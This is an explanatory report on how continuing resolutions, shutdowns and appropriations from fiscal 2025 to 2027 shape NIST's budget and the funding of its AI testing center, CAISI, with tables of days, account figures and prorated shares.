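# Continuing resolutions, government shutdowns and US federal testing of AI models

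## How Congress funds NIST, and what happens when it is late

The US Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury except under "Appropriations made by Law", so federal agencies can spend money only after Congress passes a law providing it. For most agencies, Congress writes these laws one year at a time, in 12 spending bills, and it seldom finishes them before the fiscal year begins. Agencies then run on a stopgap law called a continuing resolution (CR). If Congress has not passed a CR either, they stop most of their work in a government shutdown.

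The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, is one of the agencies funded on this calendar. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's annual money comes through the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which also funds the FBI, the Census Bureau, NASA and the National Science Foundation. One account in that bill, Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), covers CAISI and most of NIST's laboratory work. CAISI's annual funding therefore depends on when Congress settles the whole CJS bill, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

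### Authorizations, appropriations and obligations

The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024. Congress moved the start to October with fiscal 1977, and most counts of late budgets begin with that year.

An authorization is a law that creates a programme or sets a spending ceiling for it, without providing the money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit federal money for stated purposes, usually for one fiscal year. If Congress authorizes a testing programme at up to $50 million a year but appropriates $10 million, the agency has $10 million. If Congress appropriates nothing, the authorization remains law but doesn't fund any staff. A new law that gives an agency AI duties may therefore change very little until Congress passes a spending bill to fund them.

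An agency uses its appropriation by entering into obligations, which are binding commitments to spend, such as a signed contract or a salary that an employee has earned. The payment can come later. If NIST signs a contract for computing time in August and the supplier invoices it in November, the obligation dates from August. A late budget therefore matters as soon as an agency wants to hire someone or sign a contract, even if no payment would be due for months.

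### Regular appropriation, continuing resolution or lapse

On any given day, an agency that depends on annual appropriations is in one of three positions.

A **regular appropriation** gives NIST a specific amount for each of its accounts, normally for the whole fiscal year. Even if the act becomes law months into the year, it sets the total for all 12 months, and whatever NIST has already spent on temporary funding counts against that total.

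Under a **continuing resolution** (CR), NIST can temporarily keep operating, mostly at the previous year's funding rate and without starting new projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), a typical CR funds an activity until the earliest of three events: Congress enacts an appropriation for that activity, Congress enacts the relevant spending bill without money for it, or the CR expires. Congress can extend a CR with a single sentence that replaces the expiry date.

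Most CRs are interim ones that last for days, weeks or a few months. Under an interim CR, a laboratory director does not yet know the year's final budget. Congress sometimes gives up on the regular bills and passes a full-year CR, which funds agencies until 30 September and settles their budgets, largely based on the previous year's.

A **lapse in appropriations**, or "funding gap", occurs when an agency has neither a regular appropriation nor a CR. The Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money they do not have, then requires the agency to suspend most operations in a shutdown. Some employees go on furlough, which is temporary unpaid leave. Others keep working without immediate pay because the law allows certain activities to continue.

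Congress can enact some of the 12 bills without the others, so a lapse may affect only part of the government. The lapse that began in December 2018 affected agencies under seven of the bills and lasted 34 full days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps*. Whether a shutdown affects NIST depends on the status of the CJS bill.

### How often Congress relies on continuing resolutions

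Congress passes continuing resolutions (CRs) almost every year. *Federal Budget*, a 2022 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found CRs in all but three of the previous 46 fiscal years. GAO counted 47 CRs between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2022, lasting from one to 176 days. Three times in that period, in fiscal 2014, 2018 and 2019, Congress failed to pass even a CR in time and a shutdown followed.

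The Congressional Research Service counts 207 CRs over the 49 fiscal years through fiscal 2025. The only years without one were fiscal 1989, 1995 and 1997. In 21 of the 49 years, no regular appropriations bill had become law when the fiscal year began, and 16 of those 21 years came after 1997.

The number of CRs in a year is a poor guide to the length of the wait. Congress passed 21 CRs covering a total of 82 days for fiscal 2001, but a single interim CR covered 178 days for fiscal 2013. The total time under CRs has been growing. GAO put the average at three months for fiscal 1999 to 2009. Based on year-by-year figures from the Congressional Research Service, the average was 99 days for those same years and 135 days for fiscal 2010 to 2025. For fiscal 1998 to 2025 as a whole, the average is 118 days, with a low of 21 and a high of 216.

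An agency that plans for a CR of about four months is thus planning for an ordinary year.

### NIST's funding calendar since October 2024

NIST never received a regular appropriation for fiscal 2025. Two interim CRs funded the government for the first 165 days, through 14 March 2025. On 15 March President Trump signed a full-year CR covering all 12 spending bills, only the fourth full-year CR since fiscal 1998, after those for 2007, 2011 and 2013. It kept most CJS accounts at their fiscal 2024 level, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) lists two NIST accounts, including STRS, that received less because Congress removed the previous year's earmarks (money for particular local projects).

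None of the 12 appropriations bills for fiscal 2026 was law by 30 September 2025, and Congress had not passed a continuing resolution (CR). Funding lapsed across the government on 1 October and returned on 12 November, when the President signed a law that included three full-year bills (agriculture, Congress, and military construction and veterans) and a CR through 30 January 2026 for the other nine. The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill, which funds NIST, was one of the nine, so NIST reopened on temporary funding.

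Sources differ by a day on the length of this shutdown. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 42 days, from 1 October through 11 November, because it includes only full days without funding. The more common figure of 43 days includes 12 November, when the president signed the funding bill.

On 23 January 2026, a week before the CR was due to expire, the President signed a regular appropriations act that combined the CJS bill with two others, one for energy and water and one for the Interior Department and the environment. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) gives the date of signature. The act replaced NIST's CR funding with a regular appropriation that ran until 30 September 2026. It was signed 114 days after the fiscal year began, close to the long-run average delay.

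The CR expired on 30 January with six of its nine bills still unfinished, and a second lapse began on 31 January and lasted three full days. NIST appears to have escaped it because the CJS bill was one of the three that became law on 23 January. Had CJS been among the unfinished bills, NIST would have faced a second shutdown less than three months after the first. A third lapse, from 14 February to 30 April, lasted 75 full days but affected only the Department of Homeland Security.

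Congress acted unusually early for fiscal 2027, though only on a stopgap continuing resolution (CR). Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that leaders of both parties decided in July to start on a CR to avoid a repeat of the 43-day shutdown. On 21 July the House voted 220 to 205 for a version that would expire on 4 December. The Senate rewrote it, moved the expiry date to 11 December, and passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August. The House accepted the Senate's text 370 to 48 on 1 September, and Williams (2026), in *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, reports that the President signed it the following night.

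The early vote removed the risk of a shutdown on 1 October but did little to advance the regular bills. At the beginning of September, only three of the 12 had passed the House, and the Senate Appropriations Committee had sent none to the floor. The CJS bill had cleared the House committee in May and gone no further. NIST entered fiscal 2027 on a CR that would run for 72 days.

### Adding up the days

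The table assigns every day from 1 October 2024 to 11 December 2026 to one of the three positions. A day on which the President signed a new law counts under that law, except 12 November 2025, which counts as part of the lapse.

| Period | NIST's position | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 October 2024 – 14 March 2025 | Interim CRs | 165 |
| 15 March – 30 September 2025 | Full-year CR | 200 |
| 1 October – 12 November 2025 | Lapse | 43 |
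| 13 November 2025 – 22 January 2026 | Interim CR | 71 |
| 23 January – 30 September 2026 | Regular appropriation | 251 |
| 1 October – 11 December 2026 | Interim CR | 72 |
| **Total** | | **802** |

The four CR rows add up to 508 of the 802 days, or 63%. The regular appropriation covers 251 days (31%) and the lapse 43 (5%). The 802 days consist of two fiscal years of 365 days plus the first 72 days of a third.

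The end date skews these shares slightly, because the count stops in the middle of a CR. Over the 730 days of fiscal 2025 and 2026 alone, CRs account for 60%, the regular appropriation for 34% and the lapse for 6%.

For 200 of the 508 days, NIST was under the full-year CR and knew its total budget through the end of the year. Together with the days under the regular appropriation, these gave NIST a settled annual budget on 451 days. On the other 351 days, or 44% of the period, it was either closed for most purposes or working without knowing its budget for the year.

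### After 11 December 2026

As of 8 December, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the CR. The Senate was preparing one large year-end package. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists a defense policy bill, a five-year farm bill, health care changes and the renewal of a surveillance power as possible parts of it. The negotiations also depended on money for military action against Iran. NIST's funding depends on these disputes, although none of them is about NIST.

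On 8 December, House leaders released a narrower proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would extend the existing CR to 19 March 2027. It would provide full-year money under only two of the 12 bills, those for Congress and for military construction and veterans. NIST would stay on the CR for another 98 days, bringing its wait for a fiscal 2027 budget to at least 170 days.

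The Senate's package would also keep the government running only into early 2027. A regular CJS act before Christmas looked unlikely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he had heard nobody talk of finishing the regular bills and expected a CR into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If Congress passed nothing by the deadline, NIST's funding would lapse on Saturday 12 December, 13 months after the end of the 43-day shutdown.

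## NIST's budget, its buildings and its AI testing center

NIST's budget increase for fiscal 2026 gave it little spare money to soften the effects of a late budget. Its appropriation of $1,847 million was 60% higher than the year before and the largest in ten years, but almost all of the increase went to earmarks for local projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell slightly.

### Laboratory money and earmarks

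Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) covers the laboratories, central services and the coordination of standards work, according to a hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026). Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers, mainly through the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small and medium-sized firms. Construction of Research Facilities pays for new buildings and repairs to old ones.

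The Congressional Research Service lists NIST's total funding, including one-off supplemental funds as well as regular appropriations, as $1,694.3 million for fiscal 2023, $1,460.0 million for 2024, $1,156.9 million for 2025 and $1,847.1 million for 2026. Much of the variation comes from earmarks. The total fell by $303 million in fiscal 2025, when there were none, and rose when Congress restored them for 2026.

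Earmarks for named projects take up $405.3 million of the $1,249.2 million for STRS and $257.9 million of the $385.9 million for construction, according to the text of the 2026 act in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). Together they total $663.2 million, which is 36% of NIST's whole appropriation and 96% of its increase over 2025. Because the amounts are so large, the American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, FYI's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), normally leaves earmarks out of its NIST figures.

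The table separates the two kinds of money, in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STRS without earmarks | 857 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| STRS earmarks | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction without earmarks | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Construction earmarks | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
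| **Total** | **1,156.9** | **1,847.1** | **853.9** | **1,299.8** |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,156.9** | **1,183.9** | **853.9** | **1,025.2** |

Two of the 2025 figures are derived from other figures. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, puts the 2026 increase in STRS at $392 million, which implies a 2025 budget of about $857 million. Subtracting STRS and construction from NIST's 2025 total leaves $212 million for Industrial Technology Services, the same as in 2026.

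On these figures, STRS money outside earmarks fell by about $13 million, or 1.6%, in 2026, while NIST's headline budget rose by 60%. A summary of the House's 2027 bill by the House Appropriations Committee's Democratic minority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, lists $725 million for NIST research outside community projects. That is $119 million less than the summary lists for 2026, which also puts the 2026 amount at $844 million.

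The growth in NIST's own budget was in construction, which rose by $40 million. Excluding earmarks, NIST's three accounts together were 2.3% larger in 2026 than in 2025.

### Three proposals for fiscal 2027

The administration asked Congress for $853.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2027, less than half of the 2026 total. The request contains no earmarks and no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. It would cut STRS to $729.2 million, 14% below its 2026 level excluding earmarks. According to AIP's FYI, the administration said the cuts would end "wasteful spending" and accused NIST of pursuing a "radical climate agenda".

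The House Appropriations Committee approved a CJS bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. The committee's report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), recommends $1,299.8 million for NIST, including exactly $1 billion for STRS.

That $1 billion exceeds the administration's request for STRS by $271 million, but $274.6 million of it is for earmarks. The remaining $725.4 million is about $4 million less than the administration wanted, so the House bill and the request would give the laboratories nearly the same amount. The House bill would provide far more than the request for NIST as a whole, with the difference going to earmarks and the manufacturing programmes.

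Earmarks also explain why reports of the same bill disagree. AIP's FYI, which leaves out earmarks, gives NIST's total under the House bill as around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. The House committee, which includes them, gives a total of $1.3 billion and a cut of $547 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release the text of its CJS bill until 12 November. The text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is a draft for a committee vote, and its first page still gives June 2026 as the reporting date. The committee Republicans' summary of the draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but does not divide the sum by account or separate out any earmarks.

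The summary therefore does not show whether the Senate draft would give the laboratories more or less than the House bill. If the Senate matched the House on manufacturing and construction, those two accounts would take about $300 million and leave about $800 million for STRS. With few or no earmarks, STRS would be somewhat below its 2026 level and well above the House figure, but with earmarks on the scale of the House bill, the laboratories would get less than under the House bill.

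The first outcome better fits the Senate's wider treatment of research funding. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Stand Up for Science Foundation, finds that the Senate drafts keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The foundation is an advocacy group that opposes the administration's research cuts.

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested about $757 million for STRS, according to Federal Budget IQ's figures, and Congress provided about $87 million more, excluding earmarks. The House committee has not done the same for 2027, so any effort to protect the laboratory budget would have to come from the Senate.

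### How much room NIST has when money is late

NIST's slack depends less on the size of its appropriation than on how long the money lasts and how freely NIST can move it.

NIST has more time to use its money than many agencies do. Most annual appropriations expire on 30 September if an agency has not obligated them, but the 2026 act lets NIST keep its STRS and construction money "until expended", so whatever is left over carries into the next year. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency in the same act, has two years to obligate $94 million of its $582 million and must obligate the rest within the year.

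This leftover money can pay for work while NIST waits for Congress, including some work during a lapse. The act does not guarantee that NIST will have any left, and a programme that obligates its full share by September starts October with none. A late appropriation can increase the amount left over, because managers have less time to use the money. In fiscal 2026, NIST received its regular appropriation with just over eight months of the year remaining.

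The law also leaves NIST considerable freedom within STRS. Congress sets out how it expects agencies to divide their money in an explanatory statement, and the act makes some of the statement's tables binding. Detailed tables bind $4.86 billion for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the only binding table for STRS is the list of earmarks. Those projects must receive their $405.3 million, and NIST may not transfer the money to anything else. The law leaves the remaining $843.9 million almost entirely undivided.

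Congress controls that remainder mainly through notice requirements. As the House Appropriations Committee explains section 505 of the 2027 bill, an agency must write to the House and Senate subcommittees at least 30 days before making certain changes. These changes include starting or ending a programme, cutting one by 5%, and increasing one by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. The rules also cover leftover money from earlier years and income from fees.

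For a $10 million programme, both limits on increases come to $500,000. A larger addition to CAISI could therefore require a letter and a month's wait, if the committees treat the center as a separate programme or activity. The committee says the arrangement rests on "comity", meaning mutual respect between Congress and the executive branch, and warns that it may write stricter limits into law if agencies disregard its wishes.

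NIST could thus support a small unit through a funding delay if its leaders chose to. CAISI's maximum funding for 2026 is 1.2% of the $843.9 million in STRS money outside earmarks. The harder problem is that every other laboratory group draws on the same money, which the House bill would cut by 14%.

### CAISI's $10 million is a maximum

Under the 2026 act's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST is to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million to expand its AI work through CAISI. The act's own NIST paragraphs do not mention CAISI.

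"No less than" means that NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI to follow Congress's instruction, but "up to" means that it can spend anything from nothing to $10 million through CAISI. NIST could therefore meet the $55 million minimum entirely through other AI research, such as work on measurement methods.

The $10 million figure is the most Congress intended CAISI to have. It does not show how much CAISI received or that NIST has underfunded the center. The wording also weakens CAISI's position when money is short, because managers can cut its funding without departing from the explanatory statement. A minimum amount would have given it some protection.

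In its report for 2027, the House Appropriations Committee sets a minimum for NIST's spending on quantum information science ("not less than" the 2026 amount) but only a maximum for CAISI ("up to" $15 million). The committee also uses "up to" for wildfire research ($7.56 million), teaching emergency crews to fly drones ($8 million) and standards on screening synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids ($6 million). The NIST part of the report has no equivalent of the 2026 minimum for AI work as a whole.

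The $15 million is also less of an increase than it appears, because NIST would have to use some of it for a new grant programme on hardware security for AI chips and ways of verifying their location. The committee does not say how much should go to the grants. If they took $5 million, CAISI would have at most $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2026.

The committee also wants NIST to produce two documents within 180 days of the act: a security framework for AI systems, covering supply chains, model validation and continuous testing, and guidance on the security of open-source models. It supports standards for AI agents and asks for resources to help small businesses. It provides no separate money for these tasks, so they would compete with model testing for staff time, particularly the framework, which the committee links to CAISI's work.

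The Senate Republicans' summary lists artificial intelligence among the fields that the $1.1 billion for NIST should support, but it includes no figure for CAISI. Any Senate figure would be in the draft's explanatory statement, and it would only be a negotiating position because the House and Senate still have to agree on a final bill.

### The authorization bill and the $100 million question

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032.

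The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more than $20 million but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill. He promised to keep working on the number.

The $100 million figure is a rough estimate. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs, and he expected a better answer by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Roll Call reports no breakdown into staff, computing or other costs. The proposal shows that a leading supporter of CAISI considers its funding far too small, perhaps by a factor of ten, but it does not establish how much would be enough.

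Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because with $100 million and a tight limit on specialists, CAISI could buy more computing time but might not have enough people to design tests and interpret the results.

| Proposal or decision | Amount for CAISI | Effect |
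|---|---:|---|
| Explanatory statement for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Ceiling on funds that Congress has appropriated |
| House committee report for 2027 | Up to $15 million | Proposed ceiling, including grants for chip security |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million a year | Proposed authorization, which provides no money |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

The House appropriators' ceiling for 2027 is $5 million below the amount the House Science Committee would authorize for that year.

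An increase to $100 million would also be hard to fit into NIST's current budget. The $100 million would be 14% of the STRS money that the House bill leaves after earmarks, compared with 2% for the $15 million. Unless Congress enlarged STRS, NIST would have to pay for the expansion by cutting other laboratory programmes more than the bill already does.

### The state of NIST's buildings

NIST also has an older shortage, which concerns its buildings. In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on technical questions, published *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs of the National Institute of Standards and Technology*. For the report, a committee of outside experts visited NIST's campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, spoke with staff and examined NIST's data on its buildings.

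More than 60% of NIST's research facilities did not meet the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition. The maintenance backlog exceeded $800 million. The committee described leaks, power failures and poor control of temperature and humidity, which interrupted experiments and damaged equipment. It recommended spending roughly $420 million to $550 million a year on facilities for at least 12 years.

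Congress appropriated $385.9 million for construction in 2026. This included $128 million for NIST's own facilities, between 23% and 30% of the recommended amount. Two-thirds of the total was for earmarks that do not repair NIST's laboratories. NIST (2026), a budget presentation from June, labels them as external community construction projects.

The $128 million was still $40 million more than both the 2025 level and the administration's request, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2026 act, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. The increase was meant for repairs and upgrades to major research facilities, including some in Gaithersburg.

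For fiscal 2027, the administration and the House committee both propose returning to $87.8 million. At that rate, NIST would need more than nine years to clear an $800 million backlog, even if prices stayed the same and nothing else broke. At $128 million a year, it would need a little over six years.

These amounts show how much Congress has spent since 2023, not the buildings' current condition, so the 60% figure is best treated as historical. NIST's presentation suggests that basic upkeep remains a large concern. It lists $5.5 million for emergency repairs, $5.5 million for modernizing elevators and $2.6 million for life safety projects. The emergency repairs and elevators together cost $11 million, which is more than the maximum CAISI could receive in 2026.

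### Whether bad laboratories hold back AI testing

Much of NIST's traditional work depends directly on its buildings. A measurement of mass or length can fail because the room is too warm or the floor vibrates. Testing an AI model, by contrast, mostly means running software and studying its output. The testers need access to the model, enough computing power and the expertise to design the tests. They can rent the computing power from a commercial supplier, and building faults elsewhere on campus would not change their results.

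Some of CAISI's work does need specialized facilities. Tests that use classified information require secure rooms, which NIST cannot replace with ordinary office space or a rented server. Any computers that CAISI runs on campus need reliable power and cooling. The chip-security work in the House report could require hardware laboratories, and a test of whether a model helps with biological experiments may need a laboratory to check the model's advice. As CAISI takes on more of this work, it will depend more on the condition of NIST's facilities.

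For most model testing, though, the cost of repairing old buildings is more plausibly a problem than their physical condition, and that cost affects testing indirectly. Construction and STRS are separate accounts, so money NIST saves on elevators does not go to testers. The trade-off comes earlier, when appropriators divide a limited total among everything in the CJS bill.

Recent budgets show little sign of a trade-off between construction and laboratory funding. In 2026 NIST's own construction money rose by $40 million while laboratory funding fell by $13 million, which is consistent with a trade-off. But the House bill for 2027 would cut both, construction by $40 million and the laboratories by $118 million, while raising the ceiling on CAISI's funding by $5 million. The center is currently too small for construction spending to decide its budget. It competes more directly with the other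 laboratory programmes for money within STRS, and it has no guaranteed minimum.

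## Flat funding: what last year's rate allows

The CR in force since 1 October 2026 lets NIST keep spending at last year's rate, which over 72 days gives it about a fifth of a year's money. That rate constrains CAISI, whose ceiling the House wants to raise. But it is higher than the administration or the House has proposed for NIST's laboratories as a whole in 2027, since both would cut their funding.

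### From last year's appropriation to this year's share

Congress usually writes a funding formula into a CR instead of a dollar amount for each account. Section 101 of the current CR, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), funds continuing activities "at a rate for operations as provided in the applicable appropriations Acts" for fiscal 2026. One of those acts is the 2026 CJS act, and nearly all of its conditions carry over as well.

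The rate for operations is the yearly spending level that a CR permits, normally derived from the previous year's appropriation. Agencies calculate it separately for each account, following instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Section 123—Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025) gives four steps:

1. Take the full-year amount that Congress enacted for the account.
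2. Subtract any rescissions (cancellations of money) that recur under the CR.
3. Add or subtract transfers that the earlier act required in fixed dollar amounts.
4. Apply any across-the-board increase or cut in the CR.

In OMB's example, an account has a $100 million appropriation, a recurring rescission of $50 million and a required transfer of $30 million to another account. Subtracting the rescission and the transfer leaves a rate for operations of $20 million.

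The starting amount for STRS, the NIST account that pays for CAISI, is $1,249.2 million. Section 101 contains no across-the-board change. The account's 2026 funding record from OMB (2026) shows no rescission and only $1.5 million in transfers from other annual appropriations, so the rate should be very close to the starting amount.

NIST cannot use all of that at once. OMB releases appropriations in portions, a process called apportionment. During an interim CR, it usually releases a share to most accounts automatically, equal to the number of days the CR covers divided by 365, rounded to a hundredth of a percent. OMB's *Apportionment of the Continuing Resolution(s) for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) put the share at 22.19% for the first CR of fiscal 2025, which covered 81 days. For 72 days, the share is 19.73%, or about $246 million for STRS. If Congress extends the CR, OMB normally releases the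 share for the extra days without a new request.

About $80 million of the $246 million corresponds to earmarks. OMB ignores earmarks when it calculates an account's share, but their legal conditions still apply, so NIST can't treat the $80 million as extra laboratory money. That leaves roughly $166 million for everything else in the account.

An agency that needs more than its share can ask OMB for an exception, which OMB grants only in extraordinary circumstances. It will consider programmes with regular seasonal costs, programmes that began late in the previous year, and threats to life or federal property. An agency does not qualify just because it prefers to sign full-year contracts in October. OMB can also release salary money faster to prevent furloughs, but only after the agency has done what it can to cut or defer other administrative costs.

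### The most limited funding action

The released share is a ceiling, and Congress expects agencies to spend cautiously below it. Section 110 of the CR requires them to take "only the most limited funding action" that the law permits to keep projects and activities going. Under Section 109, programmes that would otherwise pay out most or all of their money at the start of the year may not do so, and may not award grants that would "impinge on final funding prerogatives".

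Both sections protect Congress's freedom to choose the final budget. If a programme had committed its whole year's money by December, a cut enacted in January would come too late to save much. OMB therefore advises agencies to operate at a "minimal level" until Congress passes their regular appropriations.

Neither section sets a percentage below the released share. A laboratory can pay its existing staff and continue tests already under way. A large optional purchase in October is harder to justify, even if the account has enough money, because it might be able to wait.

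### CAISI's share

At $10 million a year, CAISI's share for 72 days is about $1.97 million, or roughly $27,400 a day. At the House's proposed $15 million, it would be about $2.96 million. The House figure has no effect while the CR lasts, because the rate comes from the 2026 act.

This calculation assumes that NIST gives CAISI the full $10 million and prorates it like the whole account, but NIST doesn't have to do either. OMB releases money to STRS as a single account and does not require agencies to prorate the programmes within it. In principle, NIST could commit CAISI's entire $10 million in the autumn, using about 6% of the $166 million, if it could reconcile this with the instruction to take the most limited action. It could also give the center much less than $1.97 million.

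The table below, in millions of dollars, applies the same arithmetic to the current CR and to the House leaders' proposed extension to 19 March 2027.

| | 72 days (19.73%) | 170 days (46.58%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| CAISI at $10 million | 1.97 | 4.66 |
| CAISI at $15 million | 2.96 | 6.99 |
| STRS without earmarks, 2026 level | 166.5 | 393.1 |
| STRS without earmarks, House bill | 143.1 | 337.9 |

For CAISI, the difference between the two levels is about $1 million by 11 December and $2.3 million by 19 March. The center could still receive that money later but would have less time to spend it. If CAISI spent at the $10 million rate until 11 December and Congress then provided $15 million for the year, the center would have $13 million for the remaining 293 days and would need to spend 62% faster than before to use it all by 30 September. If the change came after 19 March, it would need to spend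 almost twice as fast.

STRS money does not expire, so CAISI could keep whatever it had not spent by September if NIST allowed it. The delay would still push the expansion into the following year.

NIST also has some money that does not depend on the CR's daily share. According to OMB, its STRS account began fiscal 2026 with $75.8 million left over from earlier annual and supplemental appropriations. That equals about 33 days of laboratory funding at the 2026 rate, although roughly $16 million of the account's money was set aside for disaster-relief work and old earmarks.

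NIST also has money for AI safety work from outside its annual appropriation. It received $5.7 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for federal technology projects, for a project called "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future". The project had $5.2 million available in fiscal 2026, more than half of CAISI's ceiling for that year. OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a public record of the account's funding, lists NIST as the recipient but doesn't show whether CAISI runs the project, so the money can't be counted as part of the center's budget.

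### How pay and prices shrink a flat budget

A flat budget buys less each year if pay and prices rise. A hypothetical $10 million programme might spend $7 million on staff and $3 million on computing, travel and contracts. If pay rises by 3%, the same staff cost $7.21 million, leaving $2.79 million for everything else. If other prices also rise by 3%, that $2.79 million buys almost 10% less than the $3 million did the year before. The programme can protect its computing budget only by leaving jobs unfilled.

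The effect is small over a short CR. A 3% rise in costs on CAISI's $1.97 million would be about $60,000. Federal pay rises normally take effect in January, so the current CR would end before a 2027 rise began. However, NIST is already paying the full-year cost of any rise from January 2026.

Losses accumulate when one year's flat rate becomes the basis for the next. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) explains that the CR that reopened NIST in November 2025 took its rate from the full-year CR for fiscal 2025, which was generally based on 2024 levels. In January 2026, STRS was therefore still running at its 2024 level of $857 million, excluding earmarks. If costs had risen by 3% a year, that amount would have bought what $808 million bought in fiscal 2024, and NIST would have lost $49 million in purchasing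 power without a vote in Congress to cut its laboratories.

### Interim and full-year CRs

Under an interim CR, the annual rate only determines how much an agency can use for now, but under a full-year CR it becomes the agency's budget.

The full-year CR of March 2025 made an exception to flat funding by removing the previous year's earmarks. According to the Congressional Research Service, this cut NIST's research account (STRS) by $223 million, from $1,080 million (21%), and its construction account by $80 million, from $168 million (48%). Funding for NIST's own laboratories and buildings stayed flat.

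AI funding is harder to trace because the full-year CR changed account totals, while Congress's directions on how NIST should divide STRS, including the earlier direction on AI, were in an explanatory statement. The reduction in STRS took nothing from the part of the account that pays for AI work. Congress also added nothing to that part, since the only two CJS accounts that received increases belonged to the Justice Department. A flat account total did not guarantee flat funding for each programme, and NIST's managers had more control over CAISI's budget than one would assume from the headline figure.

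Even after a regular appropriation sets its annual total, an agency can still receive its money in daily shares. OMB generally releases money by formula until it approves an account's first full-year funding plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments*. NIST received its regular 2026 appropriation on 23 January. On 6 March, OMB (2026) released another 15 days' worth of STRS and construction money, and on 20 March it released enough to last through 10 April. OMB did not approve a full-year plan for STRS until 10 April, 77 days after the President signed the act.

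### When flat funding postpones a cut

The Congressional Research Service's *Interim Continuing Resolutions (CRs)*, a 2012 review of how CRs affect agencies, points out that a CR can provide less than the eventual budget, more, or the same amount. Complaints about CRs usually assume that an agency is waiting for more money, but one that expects a cut may have more flexibility under a CR than it had planned for. The review also warns that most evidence on the effects of CRs is anecdotal.

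NIST has faced proposed cuts two years in a row. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested about $757 million for NIST's STRS account. The CR in force from November 2025 to January 2026 funded the account at an annual rate of about $857 million, $100 million more than the request. Over the CR's planned 80 days, the difference came to roughly $22 million.

Congress then rejected most of the proposed cut, leaving the laboratories only $13 million below the CR rate. Across the whole CJS bill, the administration had asked for 18.2% less than in 2025, and Congress provided 0.2% more. In 2026, last year's rate was a much better predictor of NIST's final budget than the President's request.

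The gap is even wider for fiscal 2027. The current CR funds the laboratories at a yearly rate about $115 million above the request and $118 million above the House bill. Over 72 days, NIST can use about $23 million more than either lower level would allow.

Under a CR, OMB automatically releases no money for an account if a House or Senate committee has approved a bill with no funding for the entire account by the time the CR becomes law. The rule does not apply if only the President has proposed eliminating the account, or if the bill cuts a single programme but funds the rest of the account. The House bill funds all three NIST accounts, so this rule does not block the automatic release of their shares.

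An interim CR only postpones a cut, though. NIST's spending under the CR counts toward the full-year total that Congress finally enacts. If NIST spent at the full rate until 11 December and the House figure then became law, it would have $559 million left for the laboratories for the remaining 293 days. Its daily spending would have to fall by about 17%, compared with 14% if the cut were spread over the whole year. If the CR lasted until 19 March, daily spending would have to fall by 26%.

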